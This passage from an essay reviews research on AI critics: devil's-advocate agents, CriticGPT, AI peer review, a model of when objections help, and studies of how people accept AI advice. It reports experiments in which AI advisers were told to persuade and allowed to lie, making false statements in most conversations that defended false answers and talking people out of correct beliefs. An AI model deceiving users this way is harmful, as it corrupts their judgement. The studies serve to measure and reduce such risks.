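Han and Martelaro express the size of these effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. A value of 0.8 usually counts as large. Compared with reviewing alone, the agent had an effect of 1.45 on editing, and the written prompts had an effect of 0.95. Both had an effect of 0.93 on reconsideration. Han and Martelaro acknowledge that these figures are probably too high because each group had only 15 people.

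Students did not edit significantly more or less with the agent than with the written prompts, and their average scores for reconsideration were identical. So most of this benefit may have come from the questions, which a teacher could print on paper. The difference in new ideas wasn't significant either, and students deleted four ideas with the agent and three with the prompts, although according to the paper's abstract they generated and discarded more ideas with the agent.

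The agent may still have helped by being specific. One student had proposed that software automatically merge duplicate reports. The agent objected that residents might feel the city no longer valued their efforts, and the student changed the design so that a second resident's name would appear on the existing report. Five students who used the agent revised a total of six ideas this way. Only one student who used the prompts revised an idea, and nobody who reviewed alone did. Three students who used the prompts neither added nor revised anything, and one of them said it would take a day or two to understand the conflicts properly.

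Nobody judged whether the edited designs were better. The agent had no evidence about how many residents would mind merged reports, though its objection sounds plausible. Students marked about half of the tagged objections as useful and a quarter as not useful, but these ratings measure their impressions. Some said they felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested" against the AI. Han and Martelaro rightly warn against treating that as validation, since the agent's residents were imaginary.

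The students could also mark parts of a proposal as closed to further objections, and 11 of the 15 did. Several used this to protect their decision to include a chatbot or other AI. This control lets people stop a repetitive argument, which is reasonable, but it also lets them exempt the assumption that most needs checking.

### More satisfaction

People can perform better with an AI critic and still be less satisfied with their work. In the experiment on reoffending, the groups that argued with the interactive critic of RiskComp performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. Perhaps the objections made them notice how uncertain their predictions were. If a company chose between these versions by asking users how well they had done, it would reject the one that helped most.

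The studies of AI dissent in groups with a powerful majority mostly measured participants' impressions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) put 48 Korean participants into 12 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups discussed whom to promote and which contractor to choose. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards an ambitious one. The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group did one task in an ordinary chat and the other with an AI that posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

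On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 without the AI to 5.89 with it, and satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55. Both increases were significant. Among juniors, satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96. Workload and psychological safety (the feeling that one can disagree without being punished) did not change significantly. There was no correct candidate or contractor, so the study can't show whether the groups chose better.

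The following year, the same researchers tested letting the AI speak for the junior member of a group (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*). The study involved 96 people in 24 groups. Half the groups had the AI that produced its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior member could also send the AI private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. Only the junior member knew about this. The researchers expected that hiding the source of these messages would make dissent safer.

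Juniors felt least safe when the AI relayed their views. Their average rating for psychological safety was 3.17 with the relay, compared with 4.08 when the AI made its own counterarguments and 4.25 without AI. Their satisfaction with the outcome was 3.25 with the relay and 5.08 with the AI's own counterarguments. Juniors typed somewhat more when they could use the relay, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The number of messages didn't change.

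The interviews suggest why. Several juniors had hoped their opinion would carry more weight coming from the AI, but the group passed over it. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This is almost the reverse of Nemeth's experiment, because the message came from a sincere dissenter but the listeners didn't know it. The seniors might not have listened to the junior directly either, and final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

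The 2026 paper offers little independent confirmation that counterarguments raise satisfaction. Juniors' safety scores when the AI raised its own counterarguments have the same average and spread in both papers, so the later study probably includes the 12 groups from the earlier one.

### Lasting skill

An AI critic could also teach people to find faults themselves. If the analyst learns to ask how someone chose the branches, her next report will be better even without the AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of learning over four weeks. In three sessions, 67 people judged whether news pictures with headlines were real or fake. They rated four items alone, discussed the same items with an AI and rated them again, then judged new items without help.

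The AI, built on GPT-4o with access to web search, argued with people who had answered wrongly and reinforced the judgement of those who had answered correctly. The researchers had tested it beforehand and removed the six of 55 items that it got wrong, so agreeing with it was always a good idea. When an AI critiques a new argument, people have no guarantee that it is right.

During the conversations, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. But when people judged new items alone at the end of the session, their accuracy fell over the month and was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the fall came from fake items, which they increasingly took to be real.

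It is safer to conclude that a month of being corrected by an AI didn't make people noticeably better at spotting fakes themselves than that it damaged their judgement. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* comes close to the second conclusion when it describes the 15.3-point fall as a decline from before the study started. That figure is the difference between two tests that both came straight after people used the AI. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant. People may have been tired or less vigilant just after using the AI and then partly recovered between sessions. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom with the task could explain some of the decline.

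Some participants thought otherwise. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as "progressive learners", who began sceptical and by week 4 credited the AI with teaching them. One said it had taught him to check a story against several sources. People's reports that a critic improved their thinking are therefore poor evidence that it did.

The researchers also looked for conversation styles that correlated with better results on fake items. Guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation but higher accuracy when people worked alone afterwards (0.29, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Playing devil's advocate correlated with lower accuracy during the conversation (−0.56) and, more weakly, afterwards (−0.24). The devil's-advocate figures are weak evidence against AI critics because they are based on only six cases, fewer than the minimum of ten that the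 researchers had set for including a style.

Danry told MIT News that AIs that "tell" encourage reliance, while those that "ask" help people learn but require more effort. That agrees with the older advice to human devil's advocates. But the researchers examined many conversational styles and did not assign them at random. The AI may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. In fact, guiding questions were more strongly linked to people's accuracy before they used the AI in a session (0.46) than to their accuracy afterwards.

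### Effort, timing and dose

The most obvious drawback of being challenged is the extra work. People spent about 17 minutes on an investment decision with ExtendAI and 9 with RecommendAI, and about half of the 17 minutes went to writing down their reasons. Some found this tedious or had trouble putting a vague strategy into words, and they were especially disappointed when the AI then just approved their plan. Others thought the writing was the useful part because it stopped them from investing on a whim. Of the 21 participants, 11 preferred RecommendAI and 10 preferred ExtendAI.

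Participants had other complaints. One design student felt discouraged because the agent criticised everything she could think of. Juniors who used the relay found it hard to follow the discussion while deciding what to tell the AI, and had to wait for its next turn while the conversation moved on. One junior said the group might as well decide without the AI if the outcome was going to be the same. That complaint is fair when the people with power can ignore every objection without consequences for themselves.

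Reicherts and colleagues think timing matters a lot. If the AI speaks too early, people may build on its suggestion instead of thinking for themselves, and if it speaks too late, they already have a plan to defend. One participant said that once he believed in a plan, he treated the AI's comments as noise, even though they might not have been. People who were still making up their minds said they got more from the feedback. Participants also suggested ways to reduce the writing, such as giving one line of reasoning for each trade and having the AI comment on it.

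Lee and colleagues had their AI speak once every eight messages so that each of the four people could first state a view and answer someone else. The AI asked questions in a gentle tone, and a separate check stopped it from repeating itself. After pilot tests, Han and Martelaro limited their AI to four objections per round, but they gave it a harsh tone because the professional designers they interviewed wanted sharp criticism. Most students didn't seem to mind, and one said she had skipped over the aggressive tone to get to the information. Research on human teams favors a gentler tone. Lindred Greer, a professor of organizational behavior at Stanford, told MacBride (2015) that a team's devil's advocate should be constructive and communicate carefully.

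These are sensible design choices, but none of the experiments varied the interval, the number of objections or the tone, so we can't tell from them whether eight messages is better than four or twenty. The case for asking at the right moment is a little stronger, although it also rests on interviews. The analyst should probably ask for objections after writing down why she thinks the training worked, but before drafting the report or promising the board a result.

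## How often is the AI critic wrong, and what is an objection worth?

An objection is worth checking if it has a good enough chance of being sound and would matter if it were. AI critics raise many objections that fail one of these conditions. The false claim about new sites in the analyst's report was an invented fault, and capable models still invent them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Claude Opus 4.5 of a paper on future air pollution in China. Claude objected that the paper had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine-particle pollution there. The bias is real, but the paper had corrected for it and explained how in lines 489 to 496. Kim and colleagues attribute this error to how these systems handle long documents. When a paper and its supplementary files exceed what the model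 can hold at once, it replaces some of the text with a summary and loses details.

Other objections are trivial. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a short function that should create several separate lists, but a bug makes it return the same list several times, so editing one edits them all. Pointing this out is useful. The objection that the function's name isn't very descriptive may be true, but it is useless because a better name wouldn't make the function work.

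An objection can also be true and have no bearing on the conclusion. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper left out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert who checked this for Kim and colleagues agreed that the details were missing but called the objection irrelevant, because CERN researchers keep such information internally and aren't expected to publish it. Someone who thinks physicists should publish more might uphold the objection, but it still gives no reason to think the result is wrong.

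Misses are harder to study because they leave no objection to check. Asking for more objections reduces misses but also produces more false alarms. An AI critic asked for three objections to the sales report can give the analyst the three it has most reason to believe, but if asked for twenty, it has to add suspicions it would otherwise have left out. A few of those will be right, so it catches more faults. But the report has a limited number of faults, and there is no limit to the false objections a critic could raise, so objections further down the list are less likely to be sound.

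### OpenAI's early critics

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models on human-written critiques of short summaries. In one example, a summary of a story's setting mentioned a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them.

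Most of the flaws they reported came straight from the model, so that figure depends on whether they judged its critiques correctly. Summaries with a known flaw give better evidence. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that when people wrote deliberately misleading summaries, readers noticed the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they saw eight AI critiques. Readers with help still missed more than half of the flaws. The task was also fairly easy, since a person could evaluate a summary in about ten minutes.

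The model had to write a critique even when a summary was perfect. Saunders and colleagues had it estimate separately whether an answer contained any flaw, and that estimate can be used to skip critiques of good answers. They also found that models were better at recognising flawed answers than at explaining the flaws, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. Some misses may therefore be flaws that the model detected in some sense but couldn't explain.

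Two years later, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each bug as if they had found it during a review. The contractors tried to choose bugs that an existing AI critic would miss at least once in three attempts. Each contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT.

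This is the same kind of training that teaches chat models to agree with people, but here the raters knew where a bug had been inserted, so they could easily tell whether a critique had caught it. In automated tests, critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for.

CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, even though the contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. People also tended to prefer its critiques, but it is unclear which comparison the best-known figure, 63%, refers to. According to the CriticGPT paper's abstract, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. OpenAI's *Finding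 GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the same figure for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques. In either case, a preferred critique may still contain false claims, because raters could reasonably prefer one that found a serious bug and also invented another.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than the contractors did, though less often than ChatGPT. The researchers also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments to edit, and the contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any. Their edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by people working alone. This is some of the best early evidence that a person who tests an AI's objections can remove unsound ones without losing most of the benefit. But OpenAI acknowledged that invented bugs sometimes led its trainers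 to make mistakes.

McAleese and colleagues also measured the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The more claims a critique contained, the more likely it was to catch a given bug, and models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. The researchers built a search procedure that generated many critiques and chose the one with the highest score. The score came from a model that predicted the contractors' rankings, plus an adjustable bonus for each problem raised. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques with more spurious claims, and the researchers did not know which setting was best.

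They also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again, and in 24% of cases the critique had identified something that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters working without critiques lowered the rating this much only 6% of the time. So the critic helped find overlooked faults, but most of its objections to these answers did not reveal a serious one.

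### What has changed since CriticGPT

CriticGPT received a question and a short piece of code, while newer critics can read whole projects, run programs and search the web. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer OpenAI built for Codex, its coding system. When GPT-5 was given only the lines a programmer had changed, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the rest of the code and run it, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

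The trade-off therefore applies to a given critic with a fixed set of information, and better information can improve both sides. With the list of openings, the analyst's AI critic would have been less likely to invent new sites.

Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Users can change this balance by telling the reviewer to report only problems that are critical and certain, to share as many findings as possible, or something in between.

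Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is encouraging, but the share of sound comments could be higher or lower, because a programmer may ignore a sound comment about a minor problem or make a harmless change to satisfy an unsound one. The researchers also tested how many known problems the reviewer could find with different amounts of computing. They note that this test can't show whether its new objections are correct. Someone has to check those objections directly to find out.

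### Experts check the objections one by one

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to search 2,500 published AI papers for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas or contradictions between text and tables. GPT-5 then discarded those of its own objections that looked like false alarms. The researchers checked all 316 remaining objections to 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%.

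One confirmed objection was that a paper had described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as containing 30 million. Another identified an error that invalidated three of a paper's four main theoretical results. Most were less important, and the researchers classed only 86 of the 263 as substantive. False alarms typically came from unusual notation or from the software that converts a PDF into text. In one case the software dropped a square root sign, and GPT-5 objected to an error that wasn't in the original paper.

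The 83.2% figure probably overstates the critic's accuracy. The 60 papers came from those in which GPT-5 had reported at least one substantive mistake, so they may have contained more real faults than the other papers. The researchers were also judging their own system.

Kim and colleagues studied objections that are harder to settle, and recruited 45 outside scientists to rate them. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 objections to 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Human reviewers had written some of the objections, and three AI models had written the rest, with a limit of five per paper. An objection counted as correct if it was clearly stated and the problem existed in the paper. The scientists then judged whether correct objections were significant and came with enough evidence.

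The table gives averages across papers. The last column comes from a test the researchers built afterwards, in which an AI judged reviews of 78 of the papers by the same three criteria.

| Reviewer | Correct, according to scientists | Correct, significant and well evidenced, according to scientists | Correct, significant and well evidenced, according to an AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% | not tested |
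| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 53.4% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% | not tested |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct objections were more often important. When two scientists rated the same objection, they disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was correct. That rate is as high as the share of GPT-5.2's objections that the scientists judged incorrect, so differences of a few percentage points between models are weak evidence that one is more accurate than another.

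The AI judge seems to have judged GPT-5.2 and Claude far more leniently than the scientists did. Kim and colleagues report that AI judges agree with individual experts about as often as experts agree with each other, but this evidently doesn't guarantee that they judge a similar share of criticisms favourably overall. Figures from AI judges are best used to compare critics, and with caution.

With that caution, the newer test gives some evidence about longer lists. One reviewing tool that used Claude Opus 4.7 raised 4.7 objections per paper, and 71% met the standard. Another tool with the same model raised 18.6 per paper, and 58% met it. The longer list covered only slightly more of the good objections that human reviewers had made (41% instead of 39%). But when the researchers increased GPT-5.4's limit from five objections to fifteen, it produced about twice as many and covered 42% of the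 good human objections instead of 27%, with no loss of accuracy. The low limit had probably made it leave out good objections. Once a critic has run out of good objections, asking for more makes the list less accurate.

In the largest trial of AI reviewing, the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave each of 22,977 submitted papers a labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 survey responses about the human and AI reviews. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors. They also rated them 0.38 points higher for overemphasising minor issues and 0.22 points higher for containing technical errors. These ratings are overall impressions from people who chose to respond, including some authors whose papers the reviews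 had criticised, so they can't show what share of the objections was sound.

### Counting the misses

Researchers can count the errors an AI critic misses only if they know what the errors are, and one way to know is to plant them. Bianchi and colleagues put 90 errors into copies of five papers that members of their team had written, and their system caught 60%. Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI-26 system on papers from the previous year's conference. They had one AI insert 783 errors and another judge whether the reviews mentioned them. The system caught 64%, while a single request to review the paper caught 43%. The system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors in how a paper presented its significance (45%). Its stage devoted to significance had caught 53% of the significance errors, but some of those objections didn't make it into the final review.

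Another method is to test the critic on papers whose authors have already admitted a mistake. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports a test on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found over half of the errors by itself, and the Paper Assistant Tool, a more elaborate system, found 26 (89.7%). This catch rate is much higher than the others, and the errors were real. But a critic that objected to every equation would score 100% on this measure, so a catch rate means little without the number of false alarms.

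The papers came from the SPOT collection, on which the best score was originally 21.1%. That score also covers other fields and many errors involving duplicated figures, so the difference doesn't measure progress. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which introduced SPOT, also warns that a list of known errors may be incomplete. If a paper contains an error that isn't on the list, a sound objection to it can look like a false alarm. An AI may also identify the theorem that contains an error but give an irrelevant reason, and a grader who checks only the location would count that as a catch.

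Kim and colleagues had no complete list of faults, so they compared reviewers with one another. A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, and a second human raised about 26%. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%. An AI matched the points, after the researchers had tested it on pairs they had matched by hand. Human experts are an imperfect standard. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended accepting the papers. The AI reviewers also made some points that no human had made, and scientists judged 82% of those correct. An AI review can therefore add to a human one, but neither gives much assurance that all the faults have been found.

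### When a critic removes more errors than it adds

Suppose a report makes 100 claims, of which 10 are flawed. An AI critic objects to 8 of the 10 flawed claims and to 9 of the 90 correct ones. Its catch rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, but only 8 of its 17 objections, or 47%, are sound.

If the person accepts every objection, she repairs 8 flaws and spoils 9 correct claims. The 2 flaws the critic missed are still there, so the report now has 11 errors, up from 10 before the critic reviewed it.

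Now suppose she checks each objection and upholds 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. On average, she repairs 7.2 flaws and spoils 1.8 correct claims. That leaves 2.8 original flaws and 1.8 new ones, a total of 4.6 errors. The critic is the same, so the drop from 11 errors to 4.6 comes entirely from her rulings.

These sums assume that she repairs the flaw every time she upholds a sound objection, that upholding an unsound objection always spoils a correct claim, and that all errors are equally bad. The first assumption is generous. In the study by Bianchi and colleagues, GPT-5 proposed fixes for 207 confirmed mistakes, and only 157 of the fixes (76%) were right. If her repairs succeeded that often and the failed ones left the claim flawed, about 6.3 errors would remain instead of 4.6.

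The general condition needs five quantities. Let p be the share of claims that are flawed, s the share of flawed claims that the critic flags, and f the share of correct claims that it flags. Let h be the share of sound objections that the person upholds, and g the share of unsound ones. For each claim in the report, the expected number of repaired flaws is p·s·h, and the expected number of spoiled claims is (1 − p)·f·g. The critic reduces the number of errors when

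p·s·h > (1 − p)·f·g.

In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018. For someone who accepts everything, h and g are both 1. The left side is then 0.08 and the right side is 0.09, so the condition narrowly fails.

The studies of published papers don't report f, because nobody counted all the correct claims that the AI left alone. The condition can still be checked, because it depends only on the ratio of sound to unsound objections. The number of sound objections is proportional to p·s and the number of unsound ones to (1 − p)·f. Someone who accepts every objection comes out ahead if more than half are sound. Someone who upholds 90% of sound objections and 20% of unsound ones comes out ahead if more than about 18% are sound. The shares of 82% to 86% that Kim and colleagues measured are well above both thresholds, at least where faults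 are as common as in manuscripts awaiting review. These shares don't show whether people's actual upholding rates are close to 90% and 20%.

The same arithmetic shows how many objections to ask for. The table adds two invented settings for the same critic, one where it reports only near-certain problems and one where it reports every suspected problem.

| Setting | Flawed claims flagged (of 10) | Correct claims flagged (of 90) | Errors left if the person accepts everything | Errors left if she upholds 90% of sound and 20% of unsound objections |
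| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly certain only | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5.9 |
| Original example | 8 | 9 | 11 | 4.6 |
| Every suspicion | 9 | 30 | 31 | 7.9 |

People who tend to believe the AI should ask for a short list of its most certain objections. Careful people can use a longer list, but even they do worse when the AI reports every suspected error.

So far checking has cost nothing. Trębacz and colleagues include the cost in their formula for the value of showing someone a finding:

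P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm).

Here P is a probability and C is a cost. The formula gives the expected benefit of a correct finding, minus the cost of checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues took about seven minutes per rating, calculated by dividing their total hours by the number of ratings. If each check takes seven minutes, a sound objection saves an hour of later trouble, and a false alarm wastes another twenty minutes on average, then an objection in the original example is worth about 11 minutes. A trivial complaint is worth less than zero, because it saves almost nothing even when it is true.

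### Why good work is harder to criticise

If the person's work improves, p falls, so the critic has fewer flaws to catch and more correct claims to object to. Suppose only 2 of the 100 claims are flawed, and the critic catches flaws and raises false alarms at the same rates as before. On average, it catches 1.6 flaws and raises 9.8 false alarms, so about 14% of its objections are sound. The careful person repairs 1.4 flaws and spoils 2 correct claims, which leaves the report slightly worse. For her, the critic stops helping when fewer than about 2.7% of claims are flawed. On the time estimates above, each objection now takes about 16 minutes more of her time than it saves.

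The flaws that remain in good work are likely to be subtle, so the critic also catches a smaller share of them. This is a particular problem when someone runs the same critic twice. In the original example, 4.6 errors remained after the first round, many of which the critic had already missed. If it catches only 30% of the remaining errors and still flags 10% of correct claims, a second round with the same careful rulings raises the number of errors to about 5.3. This may be why the later suggestions from Tukkinen's chatbots made her text worse.

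When the work is good, the critic therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate, or the person checking it needs to uphold fewer unsound objections. If flaws drop from 10 per 100 claims to 2, the ratio of correct to flawed claims becomes more than five times as large, so f·g has to fall to less than a fifth of its former value to keep the balance the same. An experienced analyst can achieve part of this reduction by asking only for faults that would change her conclusion and by changing her text only when she can confirm the objection.

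## Can people tell a sound objection from an unsound one?

The careful person in the calculations above upholds 90% of sound objections and 20% of unsound ones. People in experiments are much worse at telling them apart. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people factual questions and then had an AI argue against their answers. When the AI was right, 78% of people switched to its answer, and when it was wrong, 63% did. Someone who upheld sound and unsound objections at those rates would need about 45% of the critic's objections to be sound, rather than the careful person's 18%, to avoid adding errors overall.

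This experiment resembles the analyst's situation because people had already committed to an answer. The other studies mostly test whether people accept an AI's answer to a question they haven't settled for themselves. Those studies may exaggerate how readily people would accept an objection to their own answer, since people may defend a position they have taken. But someone who has asked for criticism expects to be wrong somewhere, which could make her readier to give in.

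### When an AI argues against an answer

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers assigned the adviser a true or false answer to defend. They told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant.

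The figures of 78% and 63% come from the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and questions on which people were about 90% confident on average. The difference was not quite statistically significant.

The third experiment gave the older GPT-4.5 a harder test. For the last conversation, the researchers chose the question that each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The AI still talked 42% of people out of the right answer. When it only displayed the wrong answer, without an argument, 17% switched.

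The analyst could likewise be sure that none of the trained branches had opened a new site and let an AI talk her out of it. But she can check the property department's list, while the participants weren't allowed to look anything up. They also earned nothing for being right and had no reputation at stake. Jones and colleagues note that similar studies usually find much smaller changes of mind. The 42% is good evidence that confident people can lose a correct belief this way, but it is a poor estimate of how often a professional would abandon a correct claim in her own report.

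### Persuasive arguments for false claims

In ordinary conversation, listeners can learn something from how well a person argues, because people find it hard to argue well for what they don't believe. In the fourth experiment, some of the advisers were other participants, who also had to defend an assigned answer. They persuaded 65% of people when the answer was true and 33% when it was false. They persuaded the fewest people, 26%, when they had to defend a false answer after originally giving the correct one themselves.

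The gap between true and false answers was 15 points for the AI instead of 32, though the difference between these gaps wasn't statistically significant. A model can argue as fluently for a false answer as for a true one. Jones and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which language models were better than human participants at convincing people of both true and false statements.

An AI that has permission to lie is a relevant comparison for an AI critic, even though a critic's mistakes are usually accidental. A user who asks for the best case against a conclusion is also telling the AI to argue one side regardless of the truth. If the conclusion is right, the AI has to argue for something false, and it may do so as fluently as it would argue for something true.

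Arguments for true and false answers differed in content. Jones and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.5, label features of the conversations. The AI advisers made false statements in 94% of conversations when defending a false answer and in 7% when defending a true one, but a listener can use that difference only if they know which statements are false. The advisers also used mathematics more often when defending a true answer, but this didn't make them significantly more persuasive. Flattery in an adviser's first message predicted that the person would end up agreeing, but the researchers did not vary flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement.

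An objection can be sound even if a detail in the argument for it is wrong. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. While defending the correct answer, GPT-5 repeatedly overstated the height of Mount Everest at that scale, in one case giving 0.15 mm instead of about 0.04 mm.

Some false claims were hard to defend. Another question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-ten size. The answer is day nine. When the researchers told the AI to argue for day five, which one step of arithmetic refutes, it gave up in 54% of conversations.

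Confidence helped people resist false arguments without making them nearly as resistant to true ones. Jones and colleagues combined data from all four experiments and estimated that true and false arguments were about equally persuasive to people who were 50% confident. At 90% confidence, a false argument persuaded about 60% of people who had been right, and a true argument persuaded about 77% of people who had been wrong. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right. Of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, partly because the researchers had picked questions that people often get wrong.

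### Why reports give both 73% and 80%

Two figures circulate for how often people accept an AI's wrong answers, about 80% and about 73%, and both come from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). In their experiments, 1,372 people attempted seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

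People solving puzzles could choose to consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all the experiments, the rate was 73.2%, partly because some people in the third experiment earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Those people followed wrong answers 57.9% of the time.

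Both figures leave out people who didn't open the chat. In the first experiment, people opened it for 52.8% of the puzzles it would have gotten wrong, so they took its wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles.

Some of the people who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have made the same mistake without it, because people tend to give that answer anyway. The drop in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the damage. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right, compared with 31.5% when the chatbot was available and wrong. If the chatbot affected only the people who opened it, its wrong answers lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

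Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. This plausibly describes many cases, but they inferred it from people's answers, so someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence wasn't significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it.

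These puzzles differ from the case of an AI critic because the chatbot's wrong answers agreed with most people's first thought, while an objection normally contradicts what a person thinks. The results are more useful as evidence that people often don't check an answer, even when checking takes one line of arithmetic.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

If the memo about the training programme is missing, the analyst should mark the selection objection unresolved. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked an AI model,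 Step 3.5 Flash, that got these questions wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with wrong answers prepared in advance, the rate fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared without people asking for it, the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

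In another of the experiments, people also rated their confidence. Access to the AI raised their average confidence from about 30 to about 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI's advice was usually wrong, people who followed it can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But it is reasonable to expect an AI to know about films, and people who expected this may have had good reasons to follow its advice. The researchers also chose questions the AI would fail, so the results don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use.

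The participants in these experiments weren't judging objections, but the same effect could keep people from ruling an objection "unresolved". An AI that raises the selection objection can also offer a fluent guess about how head office picked the branches. The analyst can then put that guess in her report, when she would otherwise have admitted that nobody knew.

### Rejecting an AI that is right

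Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found the opposite error. They asked 373 people to each judge whether ten written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were true or false. With each account, people saw a supposed AI lie detector's verdict and confidence. The detector was 89% accurate for some people and 54% accurate for others, and the researchers told them which they had.

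When the detector called an account a lie, people's ratings were on average 19 points closer to "truthful" than the detector's on a 100-point scale, but when it called an account true, theirs were only 5 points closer to "lie". So people discounted its lie verdicts much more than its truth verdicts. With the accurate detector, people scored 0.76 for separating lies from truths, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector alone scored 0.90, so they would have done better by copying it.

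Loconte and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2021 study by Kleinberg and Verschuere. An automatic lie detector was right 69% of the time, but when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

It is less certain that people reject accusations more as the AI becomes more confident. The gap between people's ratings and the detector's grew as the detector became more confident, but this may partly be an effect of the scale. Someone who ignores the detector and gives every account a mildly favourable rating will still be further from a confident accusation than from a hesitant one.

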